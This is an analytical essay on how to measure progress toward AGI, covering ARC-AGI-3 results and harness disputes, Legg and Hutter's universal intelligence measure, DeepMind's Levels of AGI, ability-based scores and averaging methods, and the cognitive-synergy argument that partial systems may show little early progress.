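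The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares this 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%. The comparison is unsound because Opus 5 earned its score on the harder semi-private games. With the same harness on both sets, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones.

Chollet replied that general-purpose settings are acceptable if they are available to all customers and OpenAI did not develop them for ARC-AGI-3. He ruled out harnesses built to solve the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He admitted that using different settings for different companies could make comparisons unequal, but would accept this if testers reported the settings and the cost.

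Researchers at Duke University had already built a harness that let a model run Python code to search and reorganise the record of its moves. On a version of a game called TR87, Opus 4.6 scored 0% without this harness and 97.1% with it. On another game, BP35, it scored 0% either way. ARC Prize concluded that success with a hand-made harness on games its makers have seen does not carry over to unseen ones. The Decoder likewise described TR87 as known and BP35 as unfamiliar.

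*ARC-AGI-3* gives details that weaken this conclusion. ARC Prize names three games that the researchers had available, and TR87 is not one of them. Unless the Duke team had seen TR87 some other way, their harness helped with one new game and failed on another. That is still a good reason to distrust a score from a single game, but two games are too few to show how often such help carries over to other games. The trial does show that Opus 4.6 could read the grid and send moves correctly, since it could not have scored 97.1% otherwise.

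Chollet's distinction can be hard to apply. Code that searches a record of past moves could be useful for many tasks, even if its makers developed it on these games. The clearest violation would be a harness that contains the solution, like the program that replays human moves.

When ARC Prize tested Astra in September, it published results for two harnesses. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes that it selects. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning between turns, in a form outsiders cannot read, and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores of 62.7% with the Standard harness, at a cost of $26,098, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, at a cost of $18,817.

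With the Standard harness, Astra's score rose from 38.6% at medium reasoning effort to 62.7% at maximum effort. The maximum-effort runs also cost much less, because the model finished games in fewer moves. With the adapter, Astra scored above 98% at every setting from medium upward. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that it scored 96.7% with the adapter even when testers set its reasoning effort to none. On games Astra solved with both harnesses, the adapter runs used 49% less text and were about 3.66 times as fast.

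The Next Web's headline is overstated. GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same two settings in July, yet it scored only 38.3% on easier games, so most of the gap between that score and Astra's 99.9% must come from the model. The adapter let Astra keep what it had worked out for itself.

Which of Astra's scores to use depends on what is being claimed. The human testers did not have to forget their reasoning after each move, so 99.9% is the fairer figure for judging whether the system OpenAI sells can learn unfamiliar games. The Standard scores are better for comparing models under equal conditions, and they still rise sharply, from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra. The Next Web admits that it, like others, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which mixes the effect of a new model with that of a different harness.

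### How much adaptivity does a near-perfect score show?

With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える* reports an average reduction of 51.7%. ARC Prize observed that Astra wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules, in its own shorthand, and used them to plan.

Stored answers are a poor explanation for Astra's success. Astra had no instructions, random play hardly ever gets beyond the first level, and the limit on actions leaves little room for trying everything. A system that couldn't learn during a game would almost certainly have failed, so the result is very strong evidence that Astra can adapt within a session.

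Astra also came close to meeting a criterion that ARC Prize had set in advance. The paper defines beating the test as matching human efficiency on games the system has never seen, averaged over all the private ones. Astra matched human efficiency on the 55 semi-private games. Testing on the other 55 would be a useful check, especially for later models, because each official test sends the semi-private games to a company's servers again. This makes GPT-6.2's perfect score slightly weaker evidence than it would have been in March, though it is no reason to suspect cheating.

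A more serious alternative is that companies trained their models to be good at learning this kind of game. ARC Prize released its preview games in July 2025, so developers had plenty of time to build thousands of similar ones. The games in the test would then be new examples of a kind the model already knew, whereas Chollet wanted tests that were new to the developers too.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports some evidence of this from Witness, a private set of puzzle games that Guanghan Ning built independently. Opus 5 scored about 30% on ARC-AGI-3, up from 1.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. It improved much less on Witness, where it only tied with two other models. In one Witness game, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move, apparently because the rules were common. It did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less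 familiar way.

Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar games, but his test cannot show whether Anthropic did that. ARC Prize attributes Opus 5's gain to better reasoning, and both explanations could be partly true. Running Astra on Witness would now be more informative than rerunning it on ARC-AGI-3, where it has almost no room left to improve.

A system that can quickly learn any small grid game would get a near-perfect score whether or not it could learn anything else. Such a score is therefore about as likely from that system as from a general learner, which makes the likelihood ratio close to 1. ARC Prize's definition of AGI covers any skill a human can acquire, and these games sample only a narrow range of those skills. Each game has a few controls and a definite way to win, and nothing changes until the player acts. Someone starting a new job, however, may have to decide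 what success means while customers change their minds.

ARC-AGI-3 also doesn't test permanence. Systems don't have to return to a game a month later or use what they learned in one game to do better in the next, so Astra could have scored 99.9% even if it had forgotten everything after each game.

The test also measures efficiency narrowly, because its score doesn't count how much computation a model uses. Astra's best run cost about $342 per game. Human testers got through about nine games in a session and earned at most about $185, or roughly $21 per game. Prices for running models may fall, but in September a person was still much cheaper. Unlike Chollet's measure, the score also doesn't account for what Astra knew before it started.

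According to ASCII.jp, ARC Prize described ARC-AGI-3 as a limited evaluation that uses closed environments and said that a score at or near the maximum is not proof of AGI. In November, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported the first perfect score, along with users' complaints about the model's failures. The score and the complaints are compatible, because a model can learn a new game quickly and still be unreliable at everyday work.

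## Generality and how breadth is scored

A high score on ARC-AGI-3 is a result on a single test. Russell Wallace wrote on the AGI mailing list in 2011 that a single test is of little use, because even a perfect score leaves people guessing how many other things the system can do. He wanted a compound test made of many different tasks. Goertzel copied the exchange below his essay with Wigmore.

Random sampling makes it practical to test a system on a large pool of tasks. A system that would fail 5% of the pool has a 0.95^60, or about 4.6%, chance of passing 60 randomly chosen tasks in a row. Sixty straight passes would be good evidence that the system can do at least about 95% of the pool. They would be much weaker evidence about tasks outside the pool, so the choice of pool matters more than the number of tests.

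### Doing many tasks, learning them, and transfer

People use "general" for several different abilities, such as doing many tasks and taking on new ones. A hotel's computer that answers the phone, keeps the accounts and plans the menus does many tasks, even if it can never take on another one.

If the computer arrives unable to do any of this and picks up each job from the staff, it can learn many tasks. (How little experience it needs is the question behind Chollet's measure of learning efficiency.)

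Transfer means that knowledge from one domain helps in another. The computer shows transfer if what it learned from handling overbooked rooms helps it through its first overbooked evening in the restaurant. It could learn both jobs quickly without any transfer, if it would have learned the restaurant job just as fast without handling rooms first.

A long and varied list of tasks is enough to show which skills a system already has, but to show transfer, examiners have to vary what the system did beforehand. In the harbour test, for example, the copies that had practised in the greenhouse would show transfer if they did better than the copies that had not practised there.

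Mike Tintner, a member of the same mailing list who said he knew little about software, wrote that a general intelligence had to be able to cross into any domain, including art, politics and business. It also had to use pictures and solid models as well as words and logic. He accepted that a project must start somewhere, but complained that AGI researchers kept to the few kinds of problem they were comfortable with.

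The "any domain" standard is too strict, since no person meets it. Goertzel told another reader that completely general intelligence would need infinite computing resources. Still, Tintner identified a real source of bias. Researchers who choose the tasks also decide what counts as general, and they will tend to choose tasks they know how to score.

### Many programs behind one interface

Suppose a company puts a hundred specialised programs behind one chat window, with a router that sends each request to one of them. This bundle will do very well on a test that averages scores over known tasks. Goertzel expected a "grab-bag of specialized programs" to match or beat any AGI on such a test until the AGI was rather advanced. A reader who signed as DB thought such a bundle would be extremely useful, but different from a system whose abilities in one area help in others.

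The fact that a system is a bundle of separate programs is a poor reason to say it isn't general. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* points out that the human brain also has specialised modules, and recommends testing a system as a whole, including its built-in tools. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, also judge systems by what they can do. But they count learning new skills as part of generality, because nobody can prepare a system in advance for every possible use. A bundle of finished programs can't learn new skills, so it would fail that requirement.

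Observers could also test from the outside whether a system is general or just a router that sends each request to one of a hundred separate programs. They could ask for something that none of the programs covers, or for a combination, such as rearranging a wedding party's rooms, menu and bill after an airline cancels their flight. A hundred programs make 4,950 pairs and 161,700 sets of three, so the builders could not write a special program for each combination. The router would do badly on these requests, while a general system's performance should drop much less.

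It would also help to know how the system gained its most recent ability. The system did the generalising if it could do the new task once someone explained it, but the engineer did if the task required another program.

Many current systems are somewhere in between, because a language model may use a calculator or a search engine. That seems no worse than a person using them, provided the model can also work out how to use an unfamiliar tool.

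### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

Shane Legg, who had suggested the name AGI, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter wanted a measure that did not depend on a particular list of tasks. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they began by informally defining intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

An agent, which can be a program or a person, takes turns with an environment. The agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. In one example, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, sees the coins, and wins a dollar for a correct guess. Guessing one head every time is best if the coins are fair, but a player who notices that they are biased can do better.

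Their formula adds up the agent's results over all possible environments:

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_\mu^\pi$$

Here π is the agent and Υ(π) is its universal intelligence. E is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1, and μ is one of them. V is the agent's expected total reward in μ. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen computer, called the reference machine.

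The term with K is the weight. Each additional bit halves it, so an environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024 and one with a 20-bit description about one millionth.

Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. People asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10, although a more complicated polynomial fits all four numbers and gives 58 next. With this weighting, an agent that makes the simpler guess scores higher on average.

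Deep Blue gets a very low universal intelligence score because chess takes many bits to describe, which gives it a tiny weight, and Deep Blue could do nothing in any other environment. Legg and Hutter rank it below a simple program that records which actions have earned reward after each observation and usually repeats the best one. A ranking by existing skill would surely put Deep Blue first. Universal intelligence mostly measures breadth of learning, because the agent has to discover how each environment works. It does not measure transfer separately, since the agent starts afresh in each environment.

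Nobody can calculate this score exactly, because there are infinitely many environments and no program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of all of them. The weights are also open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in a wide range of environments, but rejects the use of Occam's razor. That objection seems right for judging claims about AGI. A kitchen would take an enormous number of bits to describe, so competence in kitchens would count for almost nothing.

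Legg and Hutter suspected that people, whose brains are specialised for information from human senses, might not score much higher on their measure than some machine-learning algorithms. That result would be acceptable for a measure meant to be neutral between people and machines, but strange for a test of AGI in the usual sense.

### The practical test

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, turned the formula into a test that people can run, which they called the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient. They generated random programs in BF, a tiny programming language with eight symbols, and used each program as an environment. The agent's score is its average reward:

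$$\hat{\Upsilon}(\pi)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat V_{p_i}^{\pi}$$

N is the number of programs in the sample, p_i is one of these programs, and V̂ is the reward the agent earned in one trial of that program. The formula needs no weights because short programs turn up more often when a computer picks symbols at random until it reaches an end marker.

Some random programs never stop, and no general method can identify them in advance. Legg and Veness therefore discarded any program that needed more than 1,000 steps in one turn. They also ran each program twice, the second time with gains and losses swapped, so an agent that acts at random scores about zero.

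The choice of language still affects the result. Lisp handles lists compactly, so in a language like it, environments built on lists have short programs and come up more often. In a language like Prolog, the test would favour agents that are good with logical rules. Legg and Veness expected the choice to matter for the limited agents that people can build, though perhaps not enough to make the test useless. They considered a reference machine that resembles the real world, but it would be much harder to develop, and they settled for a very simple one.

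### How the weights change the ranking

When Wallace asked for many tasks, Tim Tyler replied that a machine could generate them, and pointed to Legg's work. Goertzel objected that there are various ways to weight the tasks, and that different systems will score highest depending on the weighting.

| | System A | System B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proving theorems | 90 | 50 |
| Calming angry customers | 40 | 80 |
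| Planning deliveries | 50 | 60 |
| Average with equal weights | 60 | 63 |
| Average with theorems at 60%, the others at 20% each | 72 | 58 |

System B scores slightly higher than System A if all tasks are weighted equally, but A scores much higher with a mathematician's weights. Both averages are correct. Leaving out a task gives it a weight of zero, so a seller of System B could drop the theorems and call the remaining tasks a test of practical intelligence.

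Goertzel's objection applies only when each of two systems is better than the other at some task, which is usually the case. If one does at least as well as the other on every task, no choice of weights can reverse their order.

Some definitions of AGI can supply the weights for tasks. Under an economic definition, a task could count in proportion to the hours people are paid to spend on it. A definition based on learning has no equally natural set of weights.

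The weights also matter less if AGI requires a decent level of ability at nearly everything. Observers can then check each ability against that level without deciding how much proving theorems should count relative to dealing with angry customers. They still have to set the level, and most recent proposals do so by comparison with people.

### Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues present DeepMind's six-level scale, the Levels of AGI, as a grid of performance against generality. A "Competent" system does at least as well as the median skilled adult. An "Expert" system reaches the 90th percentile, an "Exceptional" one the 99th, and a "Superhuman" one outperforms everyone. Deep Blue is rated exceptional but narrow. A general system is rated at a level if it reaches that level on most cognitive tasks, and physical skills are not required.

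Systems are compared only with people who have the relevant skill, so for English writing the comparison group is fluent, literate adults. This makes Competent AGI harder to achieve than it sounds. The system would have to match the median translator at translation, the median accountant at accounting, and so on across most fields, which no single person can do.

In 2023, Morris and colleagues rated language models "emerging AGI" overall, though they considered the models competent at short essays and simple coding. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) describes this rating as competent narrow AI and no level of AGI. That confuses the models' rating on a few tasks with their overall rating.

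DeepMind's scale has only two degrees of generality, "narrow" and "general". Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) propose a graded scale in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that they criticised the choice between "narrow" and "general" as too crude, and that they define five degrees by how many tasks an agent masters and how varied these are. Five degrees would help classify a system that handles most office work but no music or drawing, because neither of DeepMind's two categories fits it well.

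Morris and colleagues left the choice of tasks open, but thought a system would have to pass a very high share of them, probably below 100%. To refute a claim, they say, testers only need to find tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. They want testers to keep adding new tasks, which would also make it harder to pass with a bundle of programs.

### Ten abilities and one percentage

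*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives a more specific definition: an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. The paper bases its tests on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a psychological theory of human abilities drawn from a century of statistical work on which test scores tend to rise and fall together. It scores ten abilities from the theory, each worth 10% of the total, and a score of 100% means AGI.

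| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

GPT-5 got full marks in two areas and zero in storing memories, an uneven profile that researchers call jagged. It had improved by seven points in reasoning and six in mathematics, but not at all in speed or in either kind of long-term memory.

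OpenAI has since replaced the models that received these scores. Later models may reason much better, judging by their results on the ARC-AGI tests. But Hendrycks and colleagues class that kind of problem as on-the-spot reasoning, where GPT-5 was three points short of a perfect score. Gaining those points would have raised its total only from 57% to 60%.

People grade the tasks by hand, using the best tests available at the time. This makes the score harder to game than a fixed set of questions, though two careful graders may disagree. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn of "capability contortions", in which a system's strength in one area hides a weakness in another. For example, a model that cannot store long-term memories may instead reread a huge record of past work.

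Another score based on the same psychological theory shows how much the weights matter. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) gives half the weight to sensing and movement and divides the other half among four kinds of reasoning. A system that was perfect at all four but had no body would score 50%. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical skills, so the lack of a body would not by itself lower the system's score on their scale.

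### What an average can hide

If a system scores 100% on nine abilities and zero on the tenth, its ordinary, arithmetic average is 90%. Its geometric mean, the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together, is zero. The two calculations are

$$A=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}s_i,\qquad G=\left(\prod_{i=1}^{10}s_i\right)^{1/10}$$

where s_i is the score for one ability, A is the arithmetic mean and G is the geometric mean.

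An arithmetic mean lets strengths make up for weaknesses. This is reasonable for a student's grades in history and chemistry, but skill at mathematics does not help an assistant remember what its employer asked for yesterday. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system scoring 90% overall but zero on storing memories would have a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the score for each ability alongside the total.

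Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, prefers a stricter total. He calculates a family of averages:

$$A_p=\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here n is the number of abilities. The exponent p controls how far strengths can compensate for weaknesses: p = 1 gives the arithmetic mean, p close to 0 gives the geometric mean, and p = −1 gives the still harsher harmonic mean. Fourati then averages the results over all values of p from −1 to 1. GPT-4 drops from 27% to 7%, and GPT-5 from 58% to 24%. (Hendrycks and colleagues' own table gives GPT-5 57%.)

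Fourati supports his measure by noting that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's scores of 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2. This is weak support, because percentages on unrelated scales can be close by chance.

The stricter averages have a problem of their own near zero:

| Score on the tenth ability, with the other nine at 100% | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 90% | 0% |
| 1% | 90.1% | 63% |
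| 50% | 95% | 93% |

An improvement from 0% to 1% would hardly matter to a user, but it raises the geometric mean by 63 points. Fourati keeps the mean from falling to zero by replacing each zero with a tiny positive number, and reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5. A number a thousand times smaller would have given 8%. We can learn little about GPT-5 from either figure except that it has a score of zero.

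*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) proposes scoring a system in each family of abilities by its worst result rather than its average. To earn a level, the system would have to reach a threshold in every family. This rule is easy to understand, and it prevents strong results in one area from making up for weak results in another. The drawback is that one badly designed test could keep a good system from earning a level.

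All strict methods also depend on which abilities are necessary. A blind professor might score zero for visual processing, and a geometric mean would then put her general intelligence at zero. That is absurd, because people who cannot see can still learn and do a very wide range of intellectual work. Someone who cannot form new memories has far more trouble learning a new job. A minimum score therefore makes more sense for memory and learning than for sight, but evaluators have to decide this separately from choosing an averaging formula.

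### DeepMind's 2026 profiles

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* lists ten faculties rather than reducing a system to one number. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

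Testers would give the system a broad set of held-out tasks for each faculty, checked by an independent party. They would give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. They would then calculate the percentage of these people the system beats on each faculty. The resulting profile might show a system at the 95th percentile in reasoning and the 20th in learning.

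This human comparison is better than a grader's opinion of what an educated adult can do, but it is an easier standard than Levels of AGI uses, at least for specialised skills. Someone who can write a ten-line program may well be better at programming than most adults, but would be far below the median programmer.

DeepMind's researchers would include a system's built-in tools when testing it, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues regard web search as a way of covering up poor memory. The DeepMind researchers admit that a history test with web access measures searching instead of memory. Both approaches are useful, because a customer needs to know what the whole system can do, while a researcher who wants to know why it fails has to test it without some of its tools.

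The March 2026 paper contains profiles of three hypothetical systems and no scores for real ones. DeepMind's researchers said good tests were lacking for learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Google offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests, with entries due by 16 April and results promised for 1 June. A prize-winning test would still need the large human sample before anyone could use it to place a model on the scale.

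### Are people the right standard?

People are the only clear example of general intelligence, and psychologists already have many tests for them. Most jobs and tools also suit human abilities. When a reader objected that the usual tests were too centred on humans, Goertzel replied that people who want to build systems they can understand and work with should start with roughly human-like ones.

The reader, who signed as PK, had worried that tests made for people would miss whatever a machine could do beyond them. Legg and Hutter similarly complained that intelligence tests depend on which problems their makers choose and how they weight them, and that both choices reflect culture and values. DeepMind's researchers accept that some parts of human cognition may be irrelevant to machines. They also mention machine abilities that people lack, such as perceiving distances by laser.

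Scoring AI with categories based on human abilities can produce odd results. GPT-5 can write a page far faster than any person, but it scores 3 out of 10 for speed because that category also includes reacting to images and moving a mouse pointer.

Human tests also rely on people's abilities being correlated. Psychologists call the factor these abilities share g, for general intelligence, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* calls it surprising that AI researchers have argued about general intelligence largely without using the research on g. When a machine's abilities are as uneven as GPT-5's, a few of them don't predict the rest well, so the machine needs wider testing than a person does.

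Human abilities are the right standard for judging a claim to have built AGI, because AGI is usually defined by what people can do. They are a poorer guide to how useful or dangerous a system is. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that an AI able to engineer a pandemic or carry out complex cyberattacks on power grids could be built before AGI. Such a system could do serious harm even if it scored zero on remembering past conversations.

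## Why impressive demonstrations may come late

A score such as GPT-5's 57% measures progress only if a system partway to AGI shows partial abilities. Goertzel and Wigmore doubted this in 2011. They suspected that the nature of general intelligence was why researchers could not agree on how to tell whether a project was 25, 50 or 75 percent of the way to human-level AGI. If they were right, a sound project might have little to show until it was nearly finished.

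### The argument from interacting parts

In many complex systems, a small change in construction greatly changes what the whole system does. Goertzel and Wigmore call a property "tricky" if it depends on details in this way, and suggest that general intelligence is tricky for any system with limited computing power.

Goertzel and Wigmore's main reason is cognitive synergy, the hypothesis that a human-level system needs several components that help one another. OpenCog, the open-source AGI project that Goertzel led, was designed around several memory systems, each with its own learning process. Most of the benefit is supposed to appear only when nearly all the components are present. In their illustration, a system with all ten of its parts has human-level intelligence, one with eight is severely impaired, and one with six or seven can hardly do anything. The number ten is only illustrative,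 and they allow that a real design might have no distinct parts.

Goertzel and Wigmore also think that parts built to interact are harder to make. A chess program's memory only has to store positions in a form the program can search, but a general system's memory has to support language, planning and vision, and handle whatever those parts send back. They found that fitting a process into OpenCog usually took more work than preparing a similar one to run by itself.

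Tricky cognitive synergy is the stronger hypothesis that a partly built AGI does worse on any task than a simpler system made for it. If it is true, any test of partial progress will favour the simpler system. Goertzel and Wigmore therefore advise AGI developers not to worry much about producing compelling results along the way. They compare an unfinished AGI to two thirds of a human brain, which might not be much use.

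They acknowledged that they had proved nothing. Evidence from brain injuries is mixed. Tom Michael, who worked in neuropsychological assessment, commented below their essay that planning needs several mental processes to work together. When an injured person can no longer plan, it is hard to tell which process has failed, which fits the hypothesis. But he also mentioned injuries to a very small area of the brain that cause one rare symptom, such as confabulation, in which a person sincerely reports false memories. Many people with such injuries can still talk, recognise their friends and cook dinner.

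### An invented ten-part system

The numbers in this model are invented. A complete system has ten parts and scores 100 on some task. Each missing part multiplies the score by 0.3. A narrow rival scores 40. For comparison, the table includes a system in which each part adds 10 points.

| Parts in place | Each missing part multiplies the score by 0.3 | Each part adds 10 points | Narrow rival |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
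| 4 | 0.07 | 40 | 40 |
| 5 | 0.24 | 50 | 40 |
| 6 | 0.81 | 60 | 40 |
| 7 | 2.7 | 70 | 40 |
| 8 | 9 | 80 | 40 |
| 9 | 30 | 90 | 40 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 40 |

If the parts' contributions multiply, the system loses to its rival until the last part is in place. A visitor who saw it with eight parts would see a system that had taken far more work than the rival but scored less than a quarter as much. If the contributions add, the system ties the rival with four parts and beats it from the fifth on.

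The conclusion therefore depends on how strongly the parts interact. If each missing part multiplied the score by 0.7 instead of 0.3, the system would score 49 with eight parts and already beat its rival. The conclusion also depends on the rival's score, because even the strongly interacting system would need only eight parts to beat a rival that scored 5. An unfinished AGI is most likely to impress people on tasks for which nobody has a good special-purpose program.

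### Small improvements that need large changes

In a comment on the essay, Richard Loosemore agreed with it and went further. He imagined a space of all possible system designs and a space of all possible behaviours, with each design leading to some behaviour. Developers want this relationship to be smooth, so that slightly better behaviour needs only a slightly different design. Loosemore thought that for general intelligence it often isn't, and that a small improvement may require a design so different that nobody can find it.

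Suppose a household robot remembers the last two things its owner said, and the developers want it to remember three. They may only have to change a setting. But the robot may still confuse the three remarks after that change, because it can't represent who or what a remark is about. The developers would then have to redesign the robot's memory and its understanding of language to make what the owner would see as a small improvement.

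Goertzel and Wigmore's hypothesis explains why a good project may look bad for years, while Loosemore's explains why a promising one may stop improving, which is another reason to avoid the first-step fallacy. Loosemore expected such traps to be common. He wanted to avoid them by staying close to human psychology, reasoning that evolution must have found a fairly smooth region around the human design. Goertzel agreed that OpenCog's components were tricky internally as well as in combination, but thought careful analysis could still find designs that worked.

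Neural networks have worked better than Loosemore's account suggests. Training changes a network's weights by tiny amounts, millions of times, and these changes add up to large improvements in behaviour. His warning applies more to the design choices that training doesn't change, such as the kind of network and the way it receives its data. Staying close to nature does not guarantee success, since Numenta's researchers took the brain as their guide and still reached a dead end in 2009.

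### An excuse for any project?

The developers of a hopeless design can also say that their results will come late. In the invented model, a sound project with seven parts scores 2.7. A project whose parts will never work together might also score 2.7, so an observer could not use the score to tell them apart. Goertzel and Wigmore are right that a project without impressive results may still be on the right path, but their point gives no reason to think that it is.

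Poor results should also lower an observer's confidence a little. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a sound project has a 60% chance of showing nothing impressive at the halfway point, and a hopeless project has a 95% chance. The likelihood ratio is then 0.63, and an observer who gave the project a 5% chance of success should now give it about 3%. Only someone certain that sound projects never produce impressive results early could ignore the poor results completely.

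The ten-part model suggests that such a project could offer a predictable pattern of improvement instead. Adding the sixth and seventh parts raises the score from 0.24 to 0.81 and then to 2.7. These scores are all far below the rival's 40, but each new part multiplies the score by about 3.3. A team with a sensitive enough measure could publish this pattern and predict a score of 9 before adding the eighth part. If the prediction came true, outsiders would have some reason to expect 30 and then 100 with the ninth and tenth parts. If the score stayed at 2.7, the team would find it much harder to excuse its poor results.

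Goertzel accepted in the comments that developers who trust an approach can measure progress within it. He thought it was hard to devise a measure for people who don't trust the approach, based only on a system's accomplishments. Predictions made in advance would help, because a sceptic can check them without trusting the theory behind them.

A team could also build all ten parts in miniature, for a very simple simulated world, and then remove them one at a time. If performance collapsed each time, that would be direct evidence of strong interaction between the parts. If it fell by only a tenth, the team could no longer use interaction to explain its poor results. The miniature might behave differently from the full system, but testing it would take much less time than waiting ten years for the full system to work.

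Goertzel had been more hopeful about early tests a few years before. In *AGI Intelligence Testing* (2008), he proposed "AGI Preschool Tests" for systems that control a robot or a virtual body in a world like ours. The tests would cover several kinds of intelligence, including learning. If tricky cognitive synergy holds, a narrow program could still win any one of these tests, but a system that improved a little on all of them each time it gained a component would be interesting even if it never came first.

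### DeepMind's Atari learner

Goertzel and Wigmore listed learning to play an arbitrary video game from experience as one possible test. Two years later, *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) described a DeepMind program that learned seven games for the Atari 2600, an early home console. The program received the picture on the screen, changes in the score, a signal when the game ended and a list of possible actions, but no information about the rules.

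The program shrank each picture to 84 by 84 grey pixels and passed the last four to a neural network, which could therefore detect movement. For each action, the network estimated the total future reward. During training, the program compared its estimate for the action it had just taken with a target:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, a′ is any action available there, Q is the network's estimate, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose γ is 0.9, the action earned 1 point, and the network estimates the best next action at 5. The target is then 1 + 0.9 × 5, or 5.5. If the network had estimated 4 for the action just taken, training moves that estimate up a little. Over many games, information about a reward spreads back to the moves that led to it.

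The program used the same design and settings for every game, and it beat all earlier learning methods on six of the seven games and an expert human player on three. Much of the earlier work had relied on visual features designed by people. Here a more general method beat more specialised ones, whereas tricky cognitive synergy would lead one to expect the opposite.

However, DeepMind trained a separate network for each game. A network that had mastered Pong had to be retrained from scratch to play Breakout. The program was therefore a proof of concept for a general learning method, but much weaker evidence that a single system could have many skills.

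By 2015 the researchers had extended the method to 49 games. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* called this the first demonstration of a general-purpose agent that could learn a wide variety of challenging tasks from raw pixels. Scores were scaled so that random play was 0% and a professional games tester's play was 100%. *Learning to Play* (2026) says the program reached human-level play on all 49 games, but this overstates the result, since the same text mentions its trouble with games such as Montezuma's Revenge, where a player goes a long time without reward. In 2020 a later program succeeded on 57 games by adding a controller that managed its learning.

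Some of the history supports Goertzel and Wigmore. A backgammon program called TD-Gammon had reached a superhuman level about 20 years earlier by a similar method. Attempts to extend the method to chess, Go and checkers went less well, and many researchers decided that it only worked for backgammon. They also knew that this kind of learning could become unstable when combined with a neural network. DeepMind's program avoided much of this instability by storing its last million experiences and training on random samples of them instead of on consecutive moves, which are too much alike. Leaving out such a detail could apparently keep a program from learning, which is what "tricky" means here.

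Liang, Machado and colleagues (2015), in *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning*, identified assumptions built into DeepMind's network and put them into a much simpler method, which adds up weighted features of the screen. This method performed about as well as the deep network. But it wasn't specialised, since it used the same kind of features for every game, so its performance doesn't show that unfinished general systems lose to specialised ones.

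### Steady gains in language models

Language models are a more important case, because most recent claims to AGI concern them. In the comments on the 2011 essay, Josh Jordan suggested measuring progress by the Hutter Prize, which rewards better text compression. Goertzel replied that people could make minor gains by adjusting existing methods, and that a human-like mind connected to a compressor would do extremely well. He thought progress between these extremes might not be feasible.

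Compressing text is closely related to predicting it, since a program that can guess the next word can store the text in less space. Language models learn by predicting the next piece of text. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) reported in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that performance improved predictably on a wide range of tasks as the models grew larger. Many useful systems turned out to exist in the middle ground that Goertzel thought might be empty.

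GPT-4 does not fit the thesis well, because it was plainly useful despite being badly incomplete. Hendrycks and colleagues gave it a zero on four of their ten abilities. If each zero were a missing part in the invented model, GPT-4 would have scored 0.8 out of 100, yet it could write essays and computer code that people were willing to pay for. The comparison is loose, because an ability measured by testers is different from a component inside the system. Specialised rivals could easily have beaten it at some tasks, such as chess, but nobody had a simple program for writing essays on request.

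Goertzel could reply that language models are not unfinished AGIs in his sense. In John Koetsier's *AGI in 3 to 8 years*, he says that enlarging them or adding a few features won't produce human-level AGI, although they could greatly speed up its creation. If he is right, we can learn little from their early success about how a real AGI project would progress. But this defence makes the hypothesis hard to test, because supporters could say that any system that succeeds early was never a partial AGI. They need to say beforehand which systems would count as partial AGIs.

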